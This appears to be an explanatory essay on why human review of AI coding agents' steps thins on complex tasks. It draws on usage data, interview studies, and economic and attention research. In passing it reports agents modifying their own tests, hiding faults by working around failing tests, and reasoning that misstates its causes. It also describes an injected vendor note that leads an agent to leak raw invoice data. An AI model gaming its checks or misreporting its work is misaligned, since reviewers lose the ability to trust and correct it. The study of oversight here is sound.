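# Why human oversight thins where AI agents' tasks are hardest to judge

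## What it means to review an agent's steps

Human oversight of AI agents means watching, approving, correcting or stopping software that acts on people's behalf. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each action, usually one call to one tool, is a step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses nearly the same definitions. Anthropic estimates that people took part in 67% of the steps on complex tasks and 87% on simple ones, and treats both figures as upper bounds. The difference is puzzling because missed mistakes are hardest to find later in complex work, which is a reason to watch that work more closely.

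What a reviewer does depends partly on how the system is designed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles a developer can give the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help. An approver lets the agent plan and act but can veto its actions at certain points, and an observer only watches. Much of the concern about complex tasks is that people assigned the approver's role behave like observers.

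### One task, 200 steps

A company might want to move its billing code from an old database to a new one. A developer describes the job in a few sentences, and the agent takes about 200 steps to do it. In about 90 of them, the agent only reads files to find where the code uses the database. In the rest, it defines new tables, edits 40 files, writes and runs a script that copies the customer records across, runs the company's tests, fixes what fails and runs the tests again.

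The agent makes one mistake along the way. The company charges some customers by usage, at prices such as $0.0125 per request, but the agent gives the new price column only two decimal places, so the database rounds that price to $0.01. A customer who makes 100,000 requests in a month now gets a bill for $1,000 instead of $1,250. No command fails. The tests pass because they use prices in whole cents, and customers seldom complain about a bill that is too low. An error that triggers no visible failure and passes the available checks is called a silent defect.

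While the agent works, the developer can read its trace, the record of its actions and commentary. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a trace can include the model's reasoning in ordinary language, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other components. The trace is long and grows quickly. The reasoning may also misstate what drove an action, so the commentary is weaker evidence than the commands themselves.

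At some steps, the agent may show a permission prompt and wait for a person to approve a single action before taking it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a manual mode, which stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions instead of the person. Manual approval was the default in February, when Anthropic published its figures on involvement, but by November 2026 auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions. The developer in the example would see around a hundred prompts in manual mode and almost none in auto mode.

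When the agent finishes its work, it opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that colleagues review before anyone merges it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request includes the results of automated checks and a "diff" showing the changed lines, each of which reviewers can comment on.

### Steps, plan, result and evidence

Step-level review means judging the agent's individual actions, before or after it takes them. It can stop a harmful action in time, and it covers actions that leave no trace in the finished code, such as deleting a backup. But a reviewer can miss an error in a step that looks right. To catch the one in the billing example, the developer would have to pause at the line that creates the price column and know that some prices run to four decimals. Other steps don't show the reviewer what they will run. A request to run a setup script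 looks routine, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, yet whoever approves it authorises any code inside the script.

Sometimes a violation comes from a combination of steps rather than any single one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name are all unobjectionable. To see the violation, a reviewer has to connect the attachment with an earlier step and with the user's original restriction.

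A person can review the plan instead. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, but normally cannot edit the source until the person approves. The plan for the billing job might have five lines: map the old tables, create the new ones, copy the records, switch the code over, run the tests. A careful reviewer would be right to approve it, but the number of decimal places is too fine a detail to appear in it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that many of them treated the plan as an accurate substitute for the work. This assumes that the agent follows the plan and that the plan leaves out nothing important.

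Outcome review means judging only the finished result, here the changed files and the new database. The result contains everything that matters about the rounding error, in one line among thousands. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written took longer to understand. They also said they had to reread the whole change after each correction by the agent, since it might have altered something elsewhere.

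Last, a reviewer can check the evidence that comes with the result, such as tests for code, citations for a research report, or proofs for mathematics. Each replaces a large judgement with a smaller one. With citations, the reviewer checks that the sources exist and support the claims. If a computer has checked a proof, the reviewer can skip the argument but still has to check that it proves the intended theorem. Passing tests show that the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that agents may modify their own tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the right evidence depends on the task and the person, for instance a short account of how a data pipeline handles missing values, or a rendered page for a website. For the billing job, useful evidence would be last year's invoices computed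 from both databases and placed side by side, where the reviewer would immediately see that the usage customers' bills differ.

### Involvement, detection and correctness

Discussions of oversight often conflate three quantities: how often a person takes part, how often that person finds an error when there is one (the detection rate), and how often the final result is right.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how far detection can fall below involvement. Twenty volunteers each decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests, shown in an ordinary permission prompt with a short description of the action. A person decided every time, so involvement was 100%. The volunteers approved 66 of the 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. Detection was therefore 45% at most, and probably a little lower, because they also refused 8% of the harmless requests and some of their correct refusals may have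 been luck. The volunteers were unpaid and the scenarios were staged, so the exact figure will not apply to professionals at work. But half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than anyone sees in practice, which should have kept the volunteers alert.

The relation to correctness takes a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work contains an error, *v* the chance that a person looks at the place where it sits, and *d* the chance that someone who looks recognises it. If people repair whatever they recognise, and break nothing in doing so, the chance of a wrong result is

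*p* × (1 − *v* × *d*).

If an agent errs on 20% of tasks and a person who reviews everything catches 45% of the errors, 11% of the results are still wrong. An agent that errs on only 5% of tasks does better with no review at all. Good results therefore don't prove that oversight is good, and results need not get worse when people are less involved. At Anthropic, for example, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The most likely explanation is that the agent's error rate, *p*, fell. However, a Claude model graded the results, and it could easily have counted work with a silent defect as a success.

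Under guidance from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), human oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that standard, a hundred approvals that let the rounding error through are not effective oversight.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge on their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term for the narrower problem of keeping an agent's behaviour safe when people can evaluate it only occasionally.

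Their example was an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from time to skill, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of what a task requires. Progress on either version has stayed largely in research settings; *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

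Time and skill are also two of the five explanations for why people review complex tasks less closely. The case for a shortage of time rests mostly on arithmetic. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier events. At those speeds, reviewing 200 steps would take the developer 54 minutes or a little over two hours, without a break. Anthropic gives the number of steps as one likely reason for its own result, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under manual approval nobody can start a large task and walk away.

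Anthropic also suggests that the difference in oversight may come from trust earned through experience. Experienced users give agents more freedom, and they may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. If this fully explains the difference, complexity itself has no effect on oversight, and the difference should disappear when comparing the same person's simple and complex tasks.

Reviewers may also be unable to judge the steps. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that with an unfamiliar library they usually had to trust the model. We should expect such reviewers to miss errors in the hard steps, even when there are few steps and plenty of time. Their involvement falls only if they notice that their approval adds nothing and stop giving it. Otherwise, they can go on approving steps they do not understand.

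Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval, and it gets worse when errors are rare. If one step in 200 is wrong, a developer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time, and won't notice the wrong step if it causes no visible failure. Fatigue should worsen the review of easy and hard steps alike, and more so at the hundredth prompt than at the fifth, whereas an inability to judge the work should affect only the hard steps, regardless of how many prompts came before.

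Pressure to be fast comes from deadlines and targets, or from wanting the speed that led people to adopt the agent. Another developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that watching every step is "not scalable if I have to move fast". If pressure is the cause, the same person with the same task should review less when time is short, however difficult the task is.

| Explanation | A few hard steps | Many easy steps | What should bring good review back |
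|---|---|---|---|
| Too many steps | Review holds | People skip steps but judge well the ones they read | Fewer steps to review |
| Earned trust | Experienced users check less | Experienced users check less | A visible failure by the agent |
| Inability to judge | People miss errors even when they look | Review holds | Expertise, or a form of the work that the person can judge |
| Fatigue and rare errors | Review holds | People look but miss errors, more so late in a session | Breaks, fewer prompts, more frequent errors to find |
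| Pressure to be fast | Review thins under a deadline | Review thins under a deadline | More time, or responsibility for missed errors |

Several of these will often operate together, and a click on "approve" looks the same under all of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn against reading repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Reports of failures are slightly more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 reports at least partly to user review. In 80, the user had switched on blanket approval, typically to escape hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. In these reports, the number of prompts looks like a more common problem than users' inability to judge them. But the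 count may understate that inability, because users who approve everything never try to understand the prompts.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out cues to a problem from everything else on display. It separates a person's ability to detect a cue from lapses of attention, motivation or training. Records of use are not enough to measure that ability, because they show how often people stepped in but seldom how many errors there were to find. To measure the detection rate, a researcher has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them or by paying experts to search the same work again.

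## Theory: when checking is worth the effort, and when it is possible at all

A reviewer who spends longer on a piece of work finds more of its errors, but tends to find fewer with each extra minute. At some point, further checking is no longer worth the time. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how that point moves as work gets harder to judge.

### A model of review time

Let *q* be the probability that the work under review contains an error (for a whole task, this is the *p* of the previous section), and let *L* be the cost if the error gets through. In *t* minutes the reviewer finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* stands for how easy the work is to judge. At *k* = 0.5 a reviewer has a 39% chance of finding the error in the first minute, and at *k* = 0.01 the chance is 1%. Each minute costs *c*. The expected total cost is then

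*qL* × e^(−*kt*) + *ct*.

The next minute of review saves about *kqL* × e^(−*kt*), so the reviewer should stop when that saving has shrunk to *c*. This gives a best review time of

*t* = ln(*kqL*/*c*) / *k*

as long as *kqL* is larger than *c*. If it is smaller, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best review time is zero. A reviewer who stops at the best time finds the error with probability 1 − *c*/(*kqL*).

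Suppose a minute costs $1 and the expected loss *qL* is $100, for instance a 5% chance of a $2,000 error.

| Ease of judging (*k*) | Best review time | Detection rate | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 minutes | 98% | $2 |
| 0.05 | 32 minutes | 80% | $20 |
| 0.02 | 35 minutes | 50% | $50 |
| 0.01 | none | 0% | $100 |

As the work gets harder to judge, the reviewer spends more time checking at first, then less, and eventually none, while the share of errors found falls throughout. Review time peaks at about 37 minutes, near *k* = 0.027, where the reviewer finds 63% of errors. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to the quality of oversight. A reviewer who spends 32 minutes can find 80% of errors, while one who spends 35 minutes on harder work finds 50%.

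Complex work often carries higher stakes, which justify more review. If the expected loss at *k* = 0.01 were $500 instead of $100, the best review would take 161 minutes and find 80% of errors. So under this model, people should review complex work less only if the difficulty of judging it grows faster than the expected loss.

The number of steps also affects whether each one meets this threshold. If the $100 is spread evenly over the 200 steps of the billing job, each step carries an expected loss of 50 cents. A step is then worth reading only if *k* is above 2, which means that a minute of reading would reveal an error there at least 86% of the time. If the developer knew that all the risk lay in ten of the steps, each of those would carry $10 and would be worth reading with a *k* of just over 0.1. Having too many steps can therefore produce the same record of skipped reviews as having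 too little ability to judge them.

When an agent becomes more reliable, the reviewer can trust it more and check less, so the expected harm may not fall. Suppose the agent errs half as often, so that *qL* falls from $100 to $50. At *k* = 0.05, the best review time drops from 32 minutes to 18 and the detection rate from 80% to 60%, but the remaining expected loss is $20 in both cases. This loss equals *c*/*k* whenever any review takes place, however reliable the agent is. Improving the agent reduces the loss only once it errs so seldom that review stops altogether.

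The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that reviewers know how hard the work is to judge. Someone who believes that *k* is 0.5 when it is really 0.02 will stop after 8 minutes, expecting to have caught 98% of errors, but will have caught 14%. The model also assumes that detection approaches 100% given enough time, but a developer who doesn't know that some prices run to four decimals may never find the rounding error. It ignores false alarms and assumes that attention is as good in the fiftieth minute as in the first. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer bears the whole loss. A reviewer who expects to bear a tenth of it will not review work with a *k* below 0.1, although the company would want work reviewed down to a *k* of 0.01.

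### What checking costs an economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar threshold to every task in an economy. A company can automate a task profitably when an agent does it for less than a human wage. People can verify it when checking costs less than a budget, the most anyone would pay for the assurance. The cost of checking is

*w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*,

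where *S* is the reviewer's stock of experience, *w*(*S*) is the wage that such experience commands, and *t* is now the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience helps because an expert can foresee an outcome without waiting for it. But if a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times the wage, expert review takes half as long and costs 50% more.

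Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. A company can profit from using unchecked agents for these tasks because other people bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow, since computing power increases much faster than human experience. Automation also removes the junior work through which people used to become experts, so fewer people will be able to review agents' work in the future.

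Part of this conclusion follows from their definitions. They count a check as execution, not verification, once it becomes a routine measurement such as a unit test, so whatever they still call verification is slow and human by definition. Their summary measure, the share of tasks agents can do affordably minus the share people can check affordably, can also mislead. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks, people can check 50%, and only 30% belong to both groups. The gap is then 10 percentage points, but the risk zone covers 30% of all tasks. Neither objection undermines their point that a company may know its agents' work is unchecked and still have good commercial reasons to use it.

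### Approval without knowledge

Economists described rubber-stamping long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes has only formal authority.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. A manager who has learned the answer picks the project that suits the company best, worth *B*. A manager who hasn't learned it approves the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. If *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed and *α* is the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also the best for the manager, becoming informed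 is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the manager. The manager therefore has less reason to learn the answer when the subordinate is more capable and trustworthy. Becoming informed is worth 75% of *B* when *α* and *e* are both 0.5, and 19% when both are 0.9.

Approving an agent's steps unread can therefore be sensible, at least on average. Aghion and Tirole even saw an advantage in it, because subordinates work harder on proposals when they don't expect the boss to overrule them. That benefit does not carry over to AI agents, which need no such encouragement. Another difficulty is that the manager has to know roughly how large *α* and *e* are, and reviewers of agents learn this mostly from results.

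Some results reveal little about the quality of the work behind them. Buyers can judge some qualities before they buy, such as the style of a dress, and others in use, such as the taste of canned tuna. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence qualities, which stay hidden even in ordinary use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which a patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Car repairs raise the same problem, since the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, and the owner drives away in a working car whether or not it needed the repair.

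A silent defect is a failure of a credence quality. The company in the billing example has working software and no complaints, just as it would if the prices were right. This limits how far earned trust can justify lighter review. A year without visible failures is good evidence that an agent seldom causes visible failures, but almost no evidence of how often it rounds a price wrongly. Developers who relax their review because of such a record may be judging the agent by the wrong kind of error.

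### What automation does to the reviewer's attention

The economic models take the reviewer's abilities as given. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked how automation affects those abilities. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where machines handled normal running while a person stood by for trouble. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts can make the difficult parts of the operator's job harder.

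One reason is that people build up an understanding of a process by running it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. A developer who gets a permission prompt at step 140, after an hour on something else, is in much the same position. Skill also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that people who learn a task with an AI agent's help may never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise it. In the review-time model, *k* would then fall from year to year even if the work stayed the same.

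Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants had tried to keep operators attentive by requiring them to keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Permission prompts also demand a response, but clicking "approve" takes less thought than copying a number.

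Bainbridge also recognised that full attention might not be enough. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the decisions, a human monitor has no basis for choosing which of them to accept, and so has "an impossible task". The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable in general. For a person to check the details, the computer would have to work by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even where these are less efficient. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by working around a failing test without fixing the cause.

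Complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it appears when people are doing several things at once and their own tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A related tendency, automation bias, leads people to miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

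A complacent reviewer therefore needs fewer competing tasks, rather than the break that would help a tired one. This matters for agents because people use them largely so that they can do something else in the meantime, or run several at once, and complacency appears under those conditions. By the logic of the review-time model, however, someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their attention well. They are complacent only if they check less than the risk warrants.

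The clearest evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. The targets were no harder to recognise, so the extra misses must come from the targets' rarity. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It also occurs when targets stay in view, unlike the fleeting signals in classic vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and that only three or four in every thousand women screened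 have cancer.

Mind wandering seems to be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Expectation may matter too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce these misses, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the improvement came partly from people being more willing to report a target, and only partly from being better at seeing one.

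These experiments isolate inattention, because the searchers know what a weapon looks like. A reviewer of an agent's steps often doesn't know what the error looks like. Unsafe requests were common in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, so rarity cannot explain the misses there. The volunteers probably had too little information, or could not see what it implied. In real use, unsafe requests are rare, so inattention would cause further misses.

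### Is evaluating easier than doing?

Better incentives and fresher reviewers help only if a person can judge the work. Much research on scalable oversight starts from the hope that judging work is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that, for many tasks people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train and supervise agents on tasks they could not do themselves.

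Leike and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing it. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, though they argue that asking for an explanation helps, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. People also struggle to judge machine code, a corporate network, or a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. For such cases, Leike and colleagues propose using AI systems trained on simpler tasks to help people evaluate the results.

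Leike and colleagues support their assumption with a belief from complexity theory, the formal study of how much computation problems require. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, finding such a route can take exponentially long, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check.

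Sudoku is also harder to solve than to check, as Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether the site works. How easy that is to tell depends on what "works" includes. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

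Certificates also tend to prove only one of the two possible answers. A route proves that a round trip exists, but in general there is no known short certificate that a network has none. Reviewers usually have to establish a negative like this, that the work has no errors. In the billing job, anyone can confirm in a minute that a column with two decimals turns $0.0125 into $0.01, once someone has pointed to the line, but confirming that nothing else is wrong means going through everything. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike relies on this asymmetry to argue that a model which points out possible bugs makes a human reviewer's job much easier. That seems right for the bugs the model points out, but the lack of flagged bugs in the rest of the code is weaker evidence that the rest is correct.

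A certificate that a computer can check easily may still be too hard for a person to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a checker who makes mistakes. The chance that the person carries out a check correctly rises with effort and expertise, and falls exponentially with the amount to read and keep in mind. In one worked example, a person who checks the product of two matrices by recomputing it in full may accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time. Five small randomised checks with the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3%. But each check is also another chance to reject correct work by mistake, so the guaranteed rate of accepting a right answer falls from 94% to 91%. The example uses assumed values, and no people took part. The method also needs checks with a known chance of exposing an error. If one step in 200 is bad, checking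 a single random step has a 0.5% chance of finding it.

For some properties, checking is harder than making. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. This limits reviewers who must judge every program they receive. It matters much less when they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does.

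In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the broader objection that most goods are bad in ways their buyers don't notice. He expects that if he researched any object in his house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, he would find flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see. He expects research delegated to AI to have the same problem, because people won't know what to pay attention to.

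The discussion under the post gives harder cases, most of which have nothing like a certificate. A shopper cannot write a test that identifies the refrigerator best suited to their long-term values. If 100 workers build a product that fails when any one part fails, the worker who made one connector may not know, even after the product fails, whether that connector caused the failure. The buyer of a large C program could in principle have a computer verify it, but stating formally what the program should do may take as much work as writing the program.

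Several replies separate claims that others in the dispute conflate. One commenter observes that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until someone defines "best", so complexity theory doesn't apply. This weakens the analogy for both sides. The belief that some problems are easier to check than to solve doesn't help a reviewer who cannot say what a correct result would be.

Other commenters point out that "evaluating is easier than doing" is a different claim from "evaluating is easy". Most people can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to build one, and a hidden flaw in the chair counts against the first claim only if making a better chair would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another objection is that Wentworth infers that most important properties are hard to check from the fact that some properties are. He answers that, with a dangerous AI system, one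 property is enough if survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. That answer is persuasive for dangerous AI, but less so for a billing system, where a hidden error costs money and the company can correct it later.

In one reply, a programmer describes feeling lost when a colleague takes over the keyboard and writes the next step, because the step belongs to a plan in the colleague's head. Reviewing the colleague's finished pull request is much faster than writing it would have been. Judging whether it was the right feature to build is hard again without knowing the whole project, but gets easier a few months later, when people have used it. If this is typical, work doesn't simply get harder to evaluate as the unit grows, and reviewing a single step can be harder than reviewing the complete change that contains it.

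Even where the claim is true, it is the wrong comparison for deciding how much to review. It compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work oneself, but in the review-time model the relevant comparison is between the effort of checking and the loss that checking prevents. A developer who would need three weeks to move the billing code might need three days to review the move properly. Reviewing then takes a fifth of the time that doing the work would, but the agent finishes in an hour, and three days of review will seem excessive to anyone who has just saved three weeks.

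## Records and interviews from deployed agents

If the review-time model is right, people will sometimes check work less when they know it is hard to judge. Records of real use can show whether they do, but rarely why, so it helps to read them alongside interviews and surveys.

### Involvement in simple and complex tasks

The most direct figures are still those Anthropic published in February 2026 on tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. There was some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or autonomously finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic can't link separate requests on this service into sessions, so it analysed the calls one at a time. A Claude model read each call with the conversation around it, then judged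 how complex the goal was and whether a person was involved.

When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, the model was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. So nobody was involved in at least roughly 13% of steps on simple tasks and 33% on complex ones. The gap could be wider or narrower than 20 points, depending on how the mistaken labels are split between simple and complex tasks. "Some involvement" is a much looser standard than review, since a person can steer a task without judging any of its steps.

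Anthropic attributes the gap to the number of steps and users' experience, and does not suggest that people leave steps alone because they can't judge them. In a footnote, it writes that people may even be slower to give up approving each action in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

The data cannot show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic doesn't know how long an API user has worked with agents, and it did not compare the same person's simple and complex tasks. The labels also do not distinguish real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. Nobody needs to watch an automated test of whether an agent can find security flaws. If such tests make up more of the complex calls than of the simple ones, they would lower the involvement figure for complex calls even if nobody had relaxed their review.

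Anthropic also cannot see some of the review that happens. For example, a company's staff may check an agent's finished work in the company's own systems, which would not appear in the API traffic. Agents built on other companies' models may show a different pattern.

The stakes at each step were mostly low. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Under the review-time model, many of the other calls would not be worth reading one by one, whether or not the reviewer understood them.

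### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Because interruptions also rose, the increase in automatic approval doesn't by itself show that oversight declined.

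Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations for the same numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since people who were disappointed with it had less reason to keep using it.

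Interruptions also became more frequent as tasks became more complex. This is compatible with the fall from 87% to 67% because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose a turn on a simple task has 4 steps and people interrupt 4% of turns, while a turn on a complex task has 40 steps and people interrupt 8%. People then interrupt turns twice as often on the complex task, but they interrupt only one in 500 steps instead of one in 100.

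Claude Code's own questions increased even faster with complexity. Across 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval of an action in 11%. These questions involve people at points where they might not have stepped in themselves. They do little to catch a silent defect like the rounded price, because nothing prompts the agent to ask about it.

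Independent data differ from Anthropic's on how often agents stop to ask questions and how often users interrupt them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. The two studies cover different groups of users and may also count questions differently, since Anthropic's categories include requests for passwords and test results. Still, the agent's questions look like a less dependable safeguard than Anthropic's figures alone would suggest.

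Far more often, the developers waited for the agent to finish and then objected. They corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the final code as in sessions where it wrote part of it.

Users can only object to problems they notice. When Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner over the code, it found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, against 0.12 where people had written all of it themselves. Frequent objections can therefore go along with more defects of a kind that rarely causes a visible failure. The gap doesn't prove that lighter review caused the weaknesses, because people may hand everything to an agent on different kinds of project.

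Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. We would expect the opposite if people let agents run mainly because they can't judge the steps.

But most of that difference probably has other causes. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps up the expertise scale goes with about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% from bottom to top, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Experts may also write prompts that ask for more. So this is weak evidence that inability to judge isn't the main cause, but it fits Anthropic's suggestion that long unattended runs come from people who know what they are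 doing.

The same study divided each session's decisions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the billing job, choosing the number of decimal places in the price column is an execution decision, the kind people mostly leave to the agent.

How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the person than on the type of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, including planning, testing and security. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for 2%. This suggests that trust, habit or temperament matters more than difficulty. However, difficulty also varies within each type of activity, since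 some tests are trivial to write and others very hard. The 70% of variation that neither factor explains could include developers adjusting to how hard each task is.

### Approved prompts and harmful sessions

Six months after the first study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

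A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. People also reject plans for reasons other than mistakes, such as changing their minds or preferring another approach. Still, the same population of users readily objects to plans but almost never to individual actions, which is one reason to consider moving review from actions to plans. Neither rate measures how many bad requests users approve, which Anthropic tested separately in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

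Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run unasked. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. These people review fewer steps because of a choice they made once, possibly weeks earlier and for a different task.

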